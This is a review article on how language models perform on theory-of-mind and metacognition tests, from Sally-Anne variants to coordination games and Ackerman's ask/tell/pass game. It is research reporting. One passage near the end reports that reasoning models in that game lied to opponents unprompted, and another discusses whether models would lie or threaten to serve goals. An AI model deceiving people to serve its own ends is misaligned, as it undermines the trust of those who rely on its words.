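# Theory of mind, self-monitoring and metacognition in language models: what the tests show and whether the failures share a cause

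## What the terms mean and how a language model reads its own text

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and companies now let them write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such work seems to require two abilities that psychologists call theory of mind and metacognition. Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others know, believe and intend, and to use these representations to predict or choose actions. Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own cognitive states, such as confidence, and to use the result to control what one does. In the past few years, researchers have tested language models for both.

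Interest in these abilities comes partly from failures that ordinary users see. A user writes that she has already restarted her router twice, and the chatbot first suggests restarting it. A chatbot adding up a bill writes that 17 times 6 is 112 and uses that number in the rest of the sum, although it would have corrected the same mistake in a user's message. A model asked for films set in Lisbon names four, then repeats the fourth until it reaches its length limit. Ten people each ask for a short story about a lighthouse and get the same keeper, the same storm and nearly the same ending.

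One possible explanation for all of these failures is that a language model does not keep track of what others know or of what it has written. Whether this is right depends a good deal on how the model reads and writes text.

### One channel for everyone's words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers, which update each token's numbers using information from the tokens before it. The network then outputs, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. One such run of the network is called a forward pass.

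The program then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature sharpens the probabilities before the draw if it is below 1 and flattens them if it is above 1. At a temperature of 0.6, for example, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes roughly 66–34. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again, a cycle described in Wollowski's lecture slides *Large Language Models* (2024).

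A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a standard reference for people who run open models, explains that software converts the list of messages into this sequence, with special markers to show where each user or assistant turn begins. The sequence includes the user's question, the model's earlier replies and any document that someone pasted in.

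A standard language model has no separate signal marking which words are its own, as a speaker might have from remembering what they meant to say. This matters for nearly every experiment on self-monitoring. Suppose a model writes a sentence, and in an otherwise identical conversation a person inserts the same sentence at the same place. The two sequences are identical, so the next forward pass gives the same probabilities. The network keeps intermediate results from earlier passes to save time, but those results follow from the tokens and carry no record of who supplied them. If the model can tell its own words from someone else's, the clue must be in the sequence, either in the role markers or in how well the words match what the model would have predicted.

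According to course notes from Calvin University, one limitation of this design is that a model cannot plan the ending before it writes the beginning. This is true of the written text, since no later token exists yet, but it is less clear for the numbers inside the network, which may already make a particular topic or ending more likely before the first word appears.

### Base models, post-training and text from elsewhere

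A language model is first trained to predict each next token in a very large body of existing text. A model with only this training is called a base model. Given a question, it may answer or it may add five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. During this stage, the model never receives its own output as input. G. and Lindsey (2026) stress in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a base model learns a distribution it cannot affect, so training gives it no incentive to model the consequences of what it writes or to recognise its own writing.

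Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually combine several methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce demonstrations of good replies.
- Preference training, often by a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), shows the model pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own replies, scores them, and makes high-scoring replies more likely.

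The amount of training data differs widely between stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes one version of Olmo 3, an open model family. Its developers trained it on about 2.3 million worked demonstrations written by two older and stronger models, then on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then on about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

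In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to pick its actions. A language model's policy is its set of next-token probabilities, so on-policy text is text the model itself generated, while text from a person, a web page or another model is off-policy. Of the three methods above, only reinforcement learning in its usual form trains the model on its own fresh output.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is text a model produces for itself before it answers or acts. The model can write intermediate steps in the trace, and later forward passes take those steps as input like any other tokens. The trace is still output, so it may leave out whatever decided the answer.

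A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of a model's reply and that the model then continues. Prefilling is routine. The chat templates guide for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, shows how to insert "The answer is:" just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the model supplies only the answer. Karouzos and colleagues used a prefill to switch off reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block, after which the model went straight to its reply. In research on self-monitoring, a prefill also lets an experimenter put an error, or another model's prose, where the model's own words would normally be.

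### Entropy and surprise

Several of the later experiments measure how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The measure is entropy. If *p*ᵥ is the probability of token *v*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat.

If a vocabulary has four tokens and all are equally likely, each contributes 0.25 × 1.386, and the entropy is 1.39 nats. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the likely token contributes about 0.03 and each of the others about 0.046, for a total of roughly 0.17 nats. If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is zero. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives a figure that is easier to interpret, the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. This is four for the even distribution and about 1.2 for the lopsided one.

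The surprise of a token that has appeared is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. In the lopsided case, the likely token has a surprise of 0.03 nats and each unlikely one 4.6. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. Pretraining lowers the average surprise on human text, but only so far, because most sentences could continue in many ways and a good base model has to keep its probability spread out.

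### Sameness across replies and repetition within one

The lighthouse stories and the list of films both contain too much repetition. "Output collapse" is a convenient term for both, but the measurements differ.

Diversity loss is the narrowing of answers across separate replies to the same prompt, so it can't be detected from a single reply. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 replies to each prompt, measured, among other things, how much they differed in meaning, and compared the results with the base model's. A repetition loop occurs within one reply, when the model keeps repeating the same words or reasoning steps. Either problem can occur without the other, since a model could write the same story every time without looping, or loop on a different sentence in each conversation.

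The two also differ in whether the model could detect the repetition from its own text. In a loop, the repeated words are in the sequence that the network reads at every step. The tenth person's request for a lighthouse story usually comes in a fresh conversation, with no trace of the other nine, so the model could not tell from the text that it had written this story before. It would need some more general knowledge of what it tends to write.

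Entropy does not settle the matter either, because it is calculated over tokens, not meanings. Four equally likely synonyms give an entropy of 1.39 nats, even though they all mean the same thing. Low entropy is not a fault in itself, since a model should produce a narrow distribution after "The capital of France is".

### Theory of mind and the marble in the basket

The classic test of theory of mind measures whether someone can set aside what they know and answer from another person's point of view. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published it in 1983. In their story, a boy named Maxi puts chocolate in a kitchen cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out playing. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith told a similar story with two dolls, which is the version most people know. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to her own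 box. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and will search according to her false belief. According to the 1983 abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reprints, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the correct place in both stories, while 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds did. Forgetting explains few of the errors, since the child had lost track of where the object was at first in only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds' wrong answers. Younger children consistently name the place where the object really is, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, so they are answering from their own knowledge rather than guessing at random.

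Wimmer and Perner also told the children that the protagonist now wanted either to mislead a rival about the object or to help a friend find it. Children who had got the belief right then worked out, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one, where the object actually was. These children could not only state the protagonist's belief but also use it to predict what he would say.

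A person's epistemic state is what that person knows, believes truly, believes falsely or has no information about. Anne knows where the marble is, while Sally has a false belief about it and no information about what Anne did. Keller and Eisenmann point out that speakers fit their words to what they think their listeners know. The chatbot that recommends restarting the router fails to do this, even though the user explicitly told it what she knew. It might still answer correctly if asked whether she had already tried a restart.

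### Metacognition as monitoring and control

In the 1970s, John Flavell used the term metacognitive knowledge for what people know about their own thinking and the strategies available to them. Later researchers most often build on the framework in Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), a study of how people judge and manage their own memory. The framework divides cognition into an object level, which does the remembering or calculating, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring carries information about the object level's progress to the meta level, and control is how the meta level starts, continues or stops what the object level is doing.

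Nelson and Narens's running example is a student preparing for an exam. She judges how well she knows a chapter, which is monitoring, and decides whether to keep studying it, which is control. Either can fail alone. She may sense that she doesn't know the material and stop studying anyway, or she may study diligently but base her decisions on a bad judgement of what she knows. Nelson and Narens also describe an experiment in which people studied each item until they were sure they would remember all of them, but later recalled 49%.

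The same division applies to language models. One question is whether anything in the model tracks, for example, how likely its answer is to be wrong, and another is whether the model acts differently as a result. A casual test doesn't separate the two. A chatbot that writes "I am only 55% sure" and then books the flight anyway may have shown that it tracks its uncertainty, but it hasn't shown that this affects what it does.

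A model's stated confidence needs to be checked for both calibration and sensitivity. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the rate of success, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. It is sensitive if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity.

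Introspection, which is narrower than metacognition, means reporting one's own internal states through a process that depends on those states and not only on the visible input. Nelson and Narens treat people's introspective reports as data to be explained, distortions included, rather than as accurate accounts. The same caution suits a language model, which was trained on many human descriptions of doubt and can produce one on request. A stricter standard is privileged access, which means having information about one's own states that an observer with the same input could not work out. If a second program that reads only the question can predict the model's stated confidence as well as the model itself can, the statement is no evidence of privileged access, because the model may only have recognised that the question was hard.

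Researchers on language models do not use these terms consistently. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition and notes that many papers use "metacognition" when a model merely reviews and revises its output. The survey itself takes a broad view and counts looping, in which a model keeps repeating itself, as a metacognitive failure. That may be correct, but it assumes that looping comes from a failure of self-monitoring. Repeated words could also mechanically make further repetition more likely, in which case monitoring would play no part in whether a model loops.

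Self-monitoring is therefore better treated as a separate, narrower notion, the ability to notice and react to what one has already produced. A model that writes "17 times 6 is 112" and continues without correcting it shows a lapse of self-monitoring if it would have caught the same mistake in a user's message. If it cannot multiply 17 by 6, the mistake reflects a failure of arithmetic instead.

### Agency, provisionally

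Agency is a contested term, but a minimal definition is enough to start with, namely choosing outputs for their effects. A chatbot that asks which operating system the user has may do so because help-desk conversations usually contain that question at that point, or because the answer will rule out half of the possible faults. Only the second case counts as agency in this sense. The wording is the same in both cases, but one could tell them apart by changing the effect of the question, for instance by making the answer useless for the diagnosis, and checking whether the chatbot still asks.

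G. and Lindsey describe something close to this when they contrast simulation, in which a model predicts what a character would write, with enaction, in which it treats its outputs as actions that will shape its later inputs. They argue that post-training moves models some way from simulation towards enaction. Choosing outputs by their effects requires some expectation of how an output will affect the reader, who already knows certain things, and the text, which already contains the model's earlier words. This kind of choice comes in degrees and does not require consciousness.

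## False-belief questions: right answers that do not carry over into use

Until about 2022, language models failed false-belief tests like the story about Sally and Anne. In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, reported in a preprint that a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-3 had solved 93% of his false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds. To make sure the stories were not in any model's training data, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty of them from scratch, as Keller and Eisenmann recount. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text.

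The score depended heavily on how Kosinski counted correct answers. The version he published in 2024, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, added control stories in which the character's belief is true, for example because she watched someone move the object. A model that has only learned to name the first location gets these wrong. He also reversed every story, which made eight versions of each, and gave credit only if a model got all eight right. By this standard, the same GPT-3 model solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds.

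James Strachan and colleagues gave people and models the same tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, as when a guest criticises some curtains without realising that her host has just bought them. Here it seemed to avoid committing to an answer, because it did well when the researchers asked only whether the guest was more likely to have known or not. However, many of these tests had been in print for years, and Keller and Eisenmann point out that GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. On questions that another group wrote from scratch, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points lower than people.

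### The transparent bag

Soon after Kosinski's first preprint, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the test stories could make a model fail. In one standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she will think it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 said so. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she should no longer think the bag contains chocolate, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she would.

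The two stories share nearly all their words. A model could get the original right by learning that characters believe the label when it doesn't match the contents. With the transparent bag, the model must also infer from the material what Sam can see, and from that what she believes. Ullman made similar changes to the Sally and Anne story, such as putting the object on top of a container instead of inside it.

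Natalie Shapira and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioner's posture. Across six sets of tasks, the models had some success but struggled with stories designed to defeat shortcuts. The researchers concluded that the models relied at least partly on such shortcuts.

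### What reasoning before the answer changes

Newer models do much better on altered stories, especially if they write a reasoning trace first. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote fourteen new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because recent models may have trained on his originals. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude, running Claude with and without a reasoning trace.

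On ten of the fourteen stories, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70% without it. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it reversed itself and pointed out that Jake had packed the box and written the label himself. Mistakes like this led de Haan and colleagues to argue that reasoning makes a model more reliable at reaching answers it could already produce, but doesn't add a new kind of ability. Their evidence is indirect, because Claude with reasoning switched off is not the same as Claude before reasoning training.

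Almost every model failed the other four stories, two with transparent containers and two with objects on top of things. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent ones, and every other score was zero. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is in plain view, so Adu will see it when he comes back. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

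De Haan and colleagues also collected other researchers' results for slightly older models, including a set from a reworded version of ToMi, a collection of stories modelled on the Sally and Anne test. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of those in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4o, which does not reason first, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief questions right. Reasoning models may have learned to treat the character's belief as false whenever a story resembles the Sally and Anne test. Longer reasoning did not have a consistent effect. It lowered the true-belief score of one small model, o3-mini, from 65.5% to 28.5%, but raised that of the full o1 from 37% to 49%.

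### Mary and the mouldy chips

A model can also state correctly what a character believes and then fail to use that knowledge. Yuling Gu and colleagues measured this in *SimpleToM* (2024) with very short stories about everyday situations. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the till. Each story comes with three questions. Here the model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, predict whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, told that she paid, judge whether that was reasonable.

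GPT-4o answered over 95% of the awareness questions correctly. It predicted the right action only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance with two options. On the judgement question it scored 15.3%, far below chance, because it usually judged that Mary had acted unreasonably, as if she had known about the mould. Three-year-olds make much the same mistake when they say that Sally will look in the box, but unlike GPT-4o, they also get the belief wrong.

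Reminding GPT-4o of its earlier answer and prompting it to reason about what Mary knew raised its scores to 93.5% on the action questions and 94.7% on the judgement questions. GPT-4o could therefore work out the action from the belief, but usually didn't unless the prompt drew attention to the belief. The chatbot that suggests restarting the router may have the same problem.

In *Theory of mind benchmarks are broken for large language models* (2025), Matthew Riemer and colleagues proposed names for the two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others think or do, and functional theory of mind is the ability to use that prediction to respond sensibly to them. In their experiments, models that were good at predicting a partner often failed to adapt to it, even when the partner followed a very simple strategy. Most benchmarks consist only of questions about a story,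 so they test the literal kind.

### Choosing the same word as a partner

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues at Google (2026) tested functional theory of mind with a game in which two copies of a model had to coordinate. The researchers gave each copy a profession and showed both the same four words in random order. The copies won if they picked the same word without communicating. Their best chance was to choose a Schelling point, an option that people settle on separately because each expects the other to find it obvious.

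Suppose the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows the other's profession, which both players learn from the instructions.

| Who knows the other's profession | Word to pick | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor has to adapt |
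| Neither | bicycle | It favours neither profession |

Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the expected word in nearly every game where at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew the other's profession, most of the other models succeeded in about 20–30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word one time in sixteen, so these models were not just guessing. They failed mostly because the tailor did not allow for the surgeon's ignorance and chose "fabric" or "stitches". When neither player knew anything about the other, and the prompt did not tell the models to think about the other player's knowledge, nearly all of them failed and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble.

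The reasoning traces of many losing games contained errors about who knew what, but in many others the traces described both players' knowledge correctly and the models still chose badly. *SimpleToM* found the same gap. The evidence is preliminary because the test used only ten sets of professions and words and had no human players for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful player, also wrote the scenarios and graded the reasoning traces. "Bicycle" is the obvious choice only to a player who guesses how the list was put together, so some failures in the last condition may have little to do with theory of mind.

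### Comparisons with people

People took part in an experiment where, instead of answering a question about a character's belief as in the Sally and Anne story, they had to create the belief. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave each player a list of beliefs to produce in characters who only watched. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that an object is in the kitchen, a player could show it to him there, send him out and then move it. Some goals involved one character's belief about another's belief.

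Across 600 such tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. Its results varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, than the humans' did. The researchers also turned the tasks into ordinary questions about a finished story. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false beliefs were about eight times higher when it answered questions than when it had to act, while GPT-5 did about equally well in both formats. The comparison with humans was somewhat uneven because the 40 participants dragged objects around a screen while the models worked from text, and the researchers excluded people who failed two simple practice tasks.

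Repeated games show a similar pattern. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while a computer playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. The computer adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-4.1's average payoff was 18.5, well below people's. When it had to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its payoff rose to 27.8, which was not significantly different from people's. GPT-5 did about as well as people without being asked to predict first. It also did better than people at rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, and it adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned.

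A higher payoff does not prove that a model has understood its opponent. Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff also rose from 14.2 to 22.4 when it had to predict first, even though its predictions were worse than a coin toss. Sohail and colleagues found that players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped Gemini simply by making it less repetitive.

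### Does success require a theory of how minds work?

Some researchers argue that even good results on these tests would not show theory of mind. They take theory of mind to be an actual theory of how beliefs and desires combine to cause actions, and people use the same theory both to predict what someone will do and to work out why she did it. On this view, a system that gets the right answers by other means does not have theory of mind.

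In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this view. In their stories, Jason stands next to a box and about 50 steps from a basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong, and he likes one or both fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket". Its answers fitted a model that included beliefs, desires and distance better than they fitted any simpler rule. The test was fairly easy, since "box" was the right answer 85% of the time.

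They then moved the stories to a film festival, replacing the containers with two screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the fruit with genres. Every fruit story had an exact film counterpart. If GPT-4o had used the same theory for both, its predictions should have matched closely, but the correlation was only 0.48. When GPT-4o inferred mental states from actions, its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well across the two settings (0.78), but those about desires hardly correlated at all (0.18).

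A last experiment checked whether GPT-4o's predictions and explanations agreed with each other. Suppose it predicts that Jason will walk to the basket if he likes only apples and thinks that the box contains only oranges. If it then learns that he walked to the basket with that belief about the box, it should infer that he likes apples. More generally, the probability of a mental state *m*, given an action *a* and Jason's other mental states *n*, should follow Bayes' rule:

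*P*(*m* | *a*, *n*) ∝ *P*(*a*, *n* | *m*) × *P*(*m*)

GPT-4o's inferences did not meet either this standard or a more lenient one, which required only that GPT-4o would predict the action Jason had taken from the mental state it had inferred.

These results are good evidence that GPT-4o did not apply one consistent theory, but weaker evidence about language models in general. Muchovej and colleagues tested a single model from May 2024 and read its probabilities directly, so it could not reason before answering. They also did not measure how consistent people are on the same tasks. Waiting 85 minutes for a film and walking 50 steps may not deter people to the same degree, so even someone with a good theory of mind might answer the two sets of stories somewhat differently.

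### Tiehen's argument from causation

The philosopher Justin Tiehen reaches a more sweeping conclusion in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026). He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing that something has happened and making it happen. Tiehen's example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, where rain was 71% more likely on days when the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The likely reason is that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. *P*(rain | prayer) is therefore higher than *P*(rain), but *P*(rain | do(prayer)), the probability of rain if someone decides to pray regardless of the weather, need not be.

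Pearl holds that a system cannot learn what causes what from correlations unless it starts with some assumptions about causes. Tiehen argues that language models learn only correlations and start with no such assumptions, so they cannot understand causation. On this argument, they also cannot have a theory of mind, because a theory of mind is a theory about what causes behaviour.

According to Tiehen, people have to infer mental states that they can't see, but a model only has to deal with words for mental states, which are on the page. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible as "crying". A model can therefore pass the tests by learning which words go together, without any idea of a hidden cause.

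The argument is weakest in its claim that models learn only from correlations. Much of what people write describes experiments, plans and their results, or contains explicit causal claims. Reinforcement learning also goes beyond passive observation, because the model's outputs affect its score. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view of these systems is disputed.

Tiehen also makes a prediction that does not depend on Pearl. If language models had a theory of mind, they would constantly use it to lie, plead or threaten when doing so served their goals, and he sees little sign of this. GPT-5's success at planting beliefs in characters is some evidence against him, because it had to choose actions for their effect on what others would think. But the researchers had told it to do this, and Tiehen's prediction is about what models do unprompted. The behavior of deployed agents is better evidence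 on that.

### Misreading the scene

Other researchers think that many of the errors have little to do with beliefs. Pi and colleagues analysed Ullman's altered stories in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024). As Keller and Eisenmann summarise their findings, models often failed because they did not infer that Sam can see the popcorn through a transparent bag. When the researchers spelled this out, many of the errors disappeared. De Haan and colleagues similarly suggest that people picture the flower on the suitcase and notice at once that it is in plain view, while a model has to work this out from the word "on".

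This explains well why nearly every model failed the same four stories in 2026, when the others had become easy. However, spelling out what Sam sees is an imperfect test, because it supplies the missing physical fact but also gives the model a phrase, "sees the popcorn", that in ordinary writing goes with believing there is popcorn. Tiehen could say that the model is still only matching words.

A poor grasp of physical scenes cannot explain the results for Mary and the mouldy chips either. GPT-4o had already worked out that Mary did not know about the mould, so it had understood the scene well enough. The word game has almost no scene to misread, and its instructions state who knows what.

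GPT-4o's score rose from 49.5% to 93.5% after a reminder of what Mary knew and a prompt to think about it, which should not have happened if the model had no grasp of how beliefs lead to actions. The view that models have no theory of mind accounts for these failures more easily, and it fits GPT-4o's inconsistent answers about fruit and films, but it has more trouble explaining why some of the failures go away so readily. For GPT-4o at least, the larger problem seems to be that it doesn't use what it has worked out about others when it answers the next question. GPT-5's results suggest that this gap can narrow, although a player who has to produce a particular belief in Liam has already been directed to what Liam knows. It is harder to tell whether a model will consider what others know without a cue, which is one reason to use games like the one in Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental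 Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026), where the model has to choose whether to ask, tell or pass.

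## A game that tests what the model knows others know, and what it knows it does not know

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) made the model one of the players in a game. The model has to keep track of who believes what to choose its actions well, but it is never asked about those beliefs directly. Psychologists similarly test infants and apes by watching what they do, and Ackerman used this approach to study metacognition in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025).

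### The room and the rules

The game has two teams of two. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are their opponents. The players start in a room with an empty bag, box and basket. They put objects into these containers, move them around, and walk in and out of the room. Each container holds at most one object, and nobody can see inside.

A player in the room notices everything that happens there, while a player outside learns only who enters or leaves. The rules given to the model also state that the description it reads will leave out any movement of objects that happens while its own player is outside.

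At the end of the story, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of which container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model chooses one of three actions:

- **Ask** a player what a container holds, which costs half a point.
- **Tell** a player what a container holds, which also costs half a point.
- **Pass**, which is free.

The other players don't hear what passes between two players in an Ask or a Tell, and players may lie.

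In one story, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves the room. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a stapler in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag. The model's player has been in the room all along, so it knows the bag holds the stapler, but B still thinks it holds the apple.

| Action | Cost | B's answer | Points for the model's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | apple (wrong) | 0 |
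| Ask anyone about the bag | 0.5 | apple (wrong) | −0.5 |
| Tell B that the bag holds the stapler | 0.5 | stapler (right) | +0.5 |

Telling B is the best action here only because B is mistaken. If D had left the bag alone, B would have answered correctly without help, and passing would have earned a full point, while telling would have earned only half.

### Four tasks

Ackerman built four tasks from stories like this one. Each task contrasts situations that look similar but call for different actions.

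| Task | Who answers | Situations | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate Knowledge | B | B stayed in the room | Pass |
| | | B left and the contents changed | Tell B |
| True vs False Belief | B | B left, but the container holds what B last saw there | Pass |
| | | B left and the contents changed | Tell B |
| Self Knowledge | The model's player | The player stayed in the room | Pass |
| | | The player left while B and others stayed | Ask B |
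| Teammate vs Opponent | Varies | A teammate needs information or can supply it | Tell or ask the teammate |
| | | Only an opponent needs it or can supply it | Pass, or lie to the opponent |

The game had 26 scenarios, each a different combination of who would answer and what each player knew. Ackerman ran each scenario ten times, with different objects and containers, on 28 models released since May 2024. Each story started a new conversation with the score at 0–0, so the models could not learn from earlier turns. He balanced the tasks so that always choosing the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50%.

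Ten people also played each scenario once. Ackerman recruited them through Slack channels about AI alignment and expected them to be more attentive than average, so he used their results only to check that the stories were clear and the tasks possible.

To check whether models might have seen similar games in training, he searched four public collections of training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens, for twelve distinctive phrases from the game. Six never appeared, and most of the others were rare. The search is not conclusive, because companies don't publish the data behind their leading models, but the game is less familiar than the story of Sally and her marble.

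### Playing without a reasoning trace

Some models had to reply with only an action. The first token of the reply determines whether the model asks, tells or passes, so the model has to work out who knows what in a single forward pass.

Ackerman reports that in these conditions, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The newest models matched people on the tasks about other players, but no model was notably above chance on Self Knowledge. The chat version of GPT-5.2, for example, scored 98.3% on both Teammate Knowledge and True vs False Belief and exactly 50% on Self Knowledge. People did about equally well on all four tasks.

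The claim about older models is a little too strong. Ackerman gives separate figures for seven of the more capable models, and all seven scored at least 76.7% on Teammate Knowledge, including GPT-4o, which is over a year older than GPT-5.

A model could also get every Teammate Knowledge question right without working out what B believes, by telling B the answer if B has left the room and passing if B has stayed. The same rule would score only 50% on True vs False Belief, where B has always left. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this pattern, with 98.3% on Teammate Knowledge and 60% on True vs False Belief. In one story, C put an orange in the bag, and then B and C left. Nobody touched the bag afterwards, but Claude gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. GPT-5.2's high score on both tasks is therefore much better evidence that a model keeps track of beliefs than a high score on Teammate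 Knowledge alone.

A model could solve Self Knowledge with an equally simple rule, by asking B whenever its own player has left the room and passing otherwise. The models did not use this rule. Five of the seven scored exactly 50%, the score a model gets by passing every time. These five apparently did not distinguish between having stayed in the room and having left it.

Ackerman also found that, among models without a reasoning trace, scores on the three tasks about other players were generally correlated with each other. Self Knowledge scores correlated with none of them, and did not improve with a model's general ability or release date either. He takes this as a sign that modelling oneself is a separate ability. But the lack of correlation adds little to the scores themselves, because if nearly all models score close to 50% on Self Knowledge, there is hardly any variation for another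 score to correlate with.

### What a reasoning trace changes

When models could reason, either in a reasoning trace or in the reply, the best were nearly perfect on all four tasks. Even older models did well on the tasks about other players. Self Knowledge was still harder, but several recent models reached human level, and more capable models tended to do better.

Reasoning improved the models most at holding back information. Without it, they tended to give information to whichever player was going to answer, even if that player already had the right belief or was an opponent. In the orange example, Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning began with a plan to help B answer. It then went back over the story and identified that B had seen the orange go into the bag, and the model passed.

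Reasoning also led models to lie. Suppose C, an opponent, will have to say what is in the bag and correctly believes that it is an apple. If the model passes, the other team gains a point. If the model tells C that the bag holds a brick, and C believes it, the model's team loses half a point but the opponents miss out on a whole one. If C is already wrong, the lie loses half a point for nothing. Models with a reasoning trace were much better at telling these cases apart. Without a reasoning trace, the seven weakest models made the right choice only 8.3% of the time.

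The models lied without being told to. This is some evidence against Tiehen's view that language models show little sign of lying to serve their goals, but here the goal came from the game and the rules allowed lying.

GPT-5's responses to one Self Knowledge story show how reasoning can help in that category. C put an apple in the box, the model's player left, and the others stayed. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed its turn. With reasoning, it wrote that the others could have moved things without its knowledge, weighed the drawback of asking against the risk of being wrong, and asked B.

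Models were also more likely to succeed at Self Knowledge if their traces retold the story in the first person ("I leave the room") than if they kept the prompt's "you". Ackerman suggests that the first person may lead a model to treat itself as a player bound by the same rules as everyone else. In one trace, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote as "I", realised that its information was out of date and asked B. In another, it wrote about "you (A)", decided that nothing could have changed because the story mentioned no change, and passed instead of asking. But it also passed in a third story after reasoning in the first person throughout. The models chose their own wording, so the first person may simply be more common in traces that are better for other reasons.

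### Making the stories longer

If a model keeps track of what each player believes, stories should be harder for it when those beliefs change more often, and extra events that change nobody's knowledge should matter less. Ackerman tested this by lengthening the stories in two ways. One set of stories had more events but no more changes in what anyone knew or believed. Another had more such changes, and he compared it with stories that had the same number of events but fewer changes. In one story with several changes, B is outside while someone moves the object B saw and later moves it back, so B's belief becomes false and then true again.

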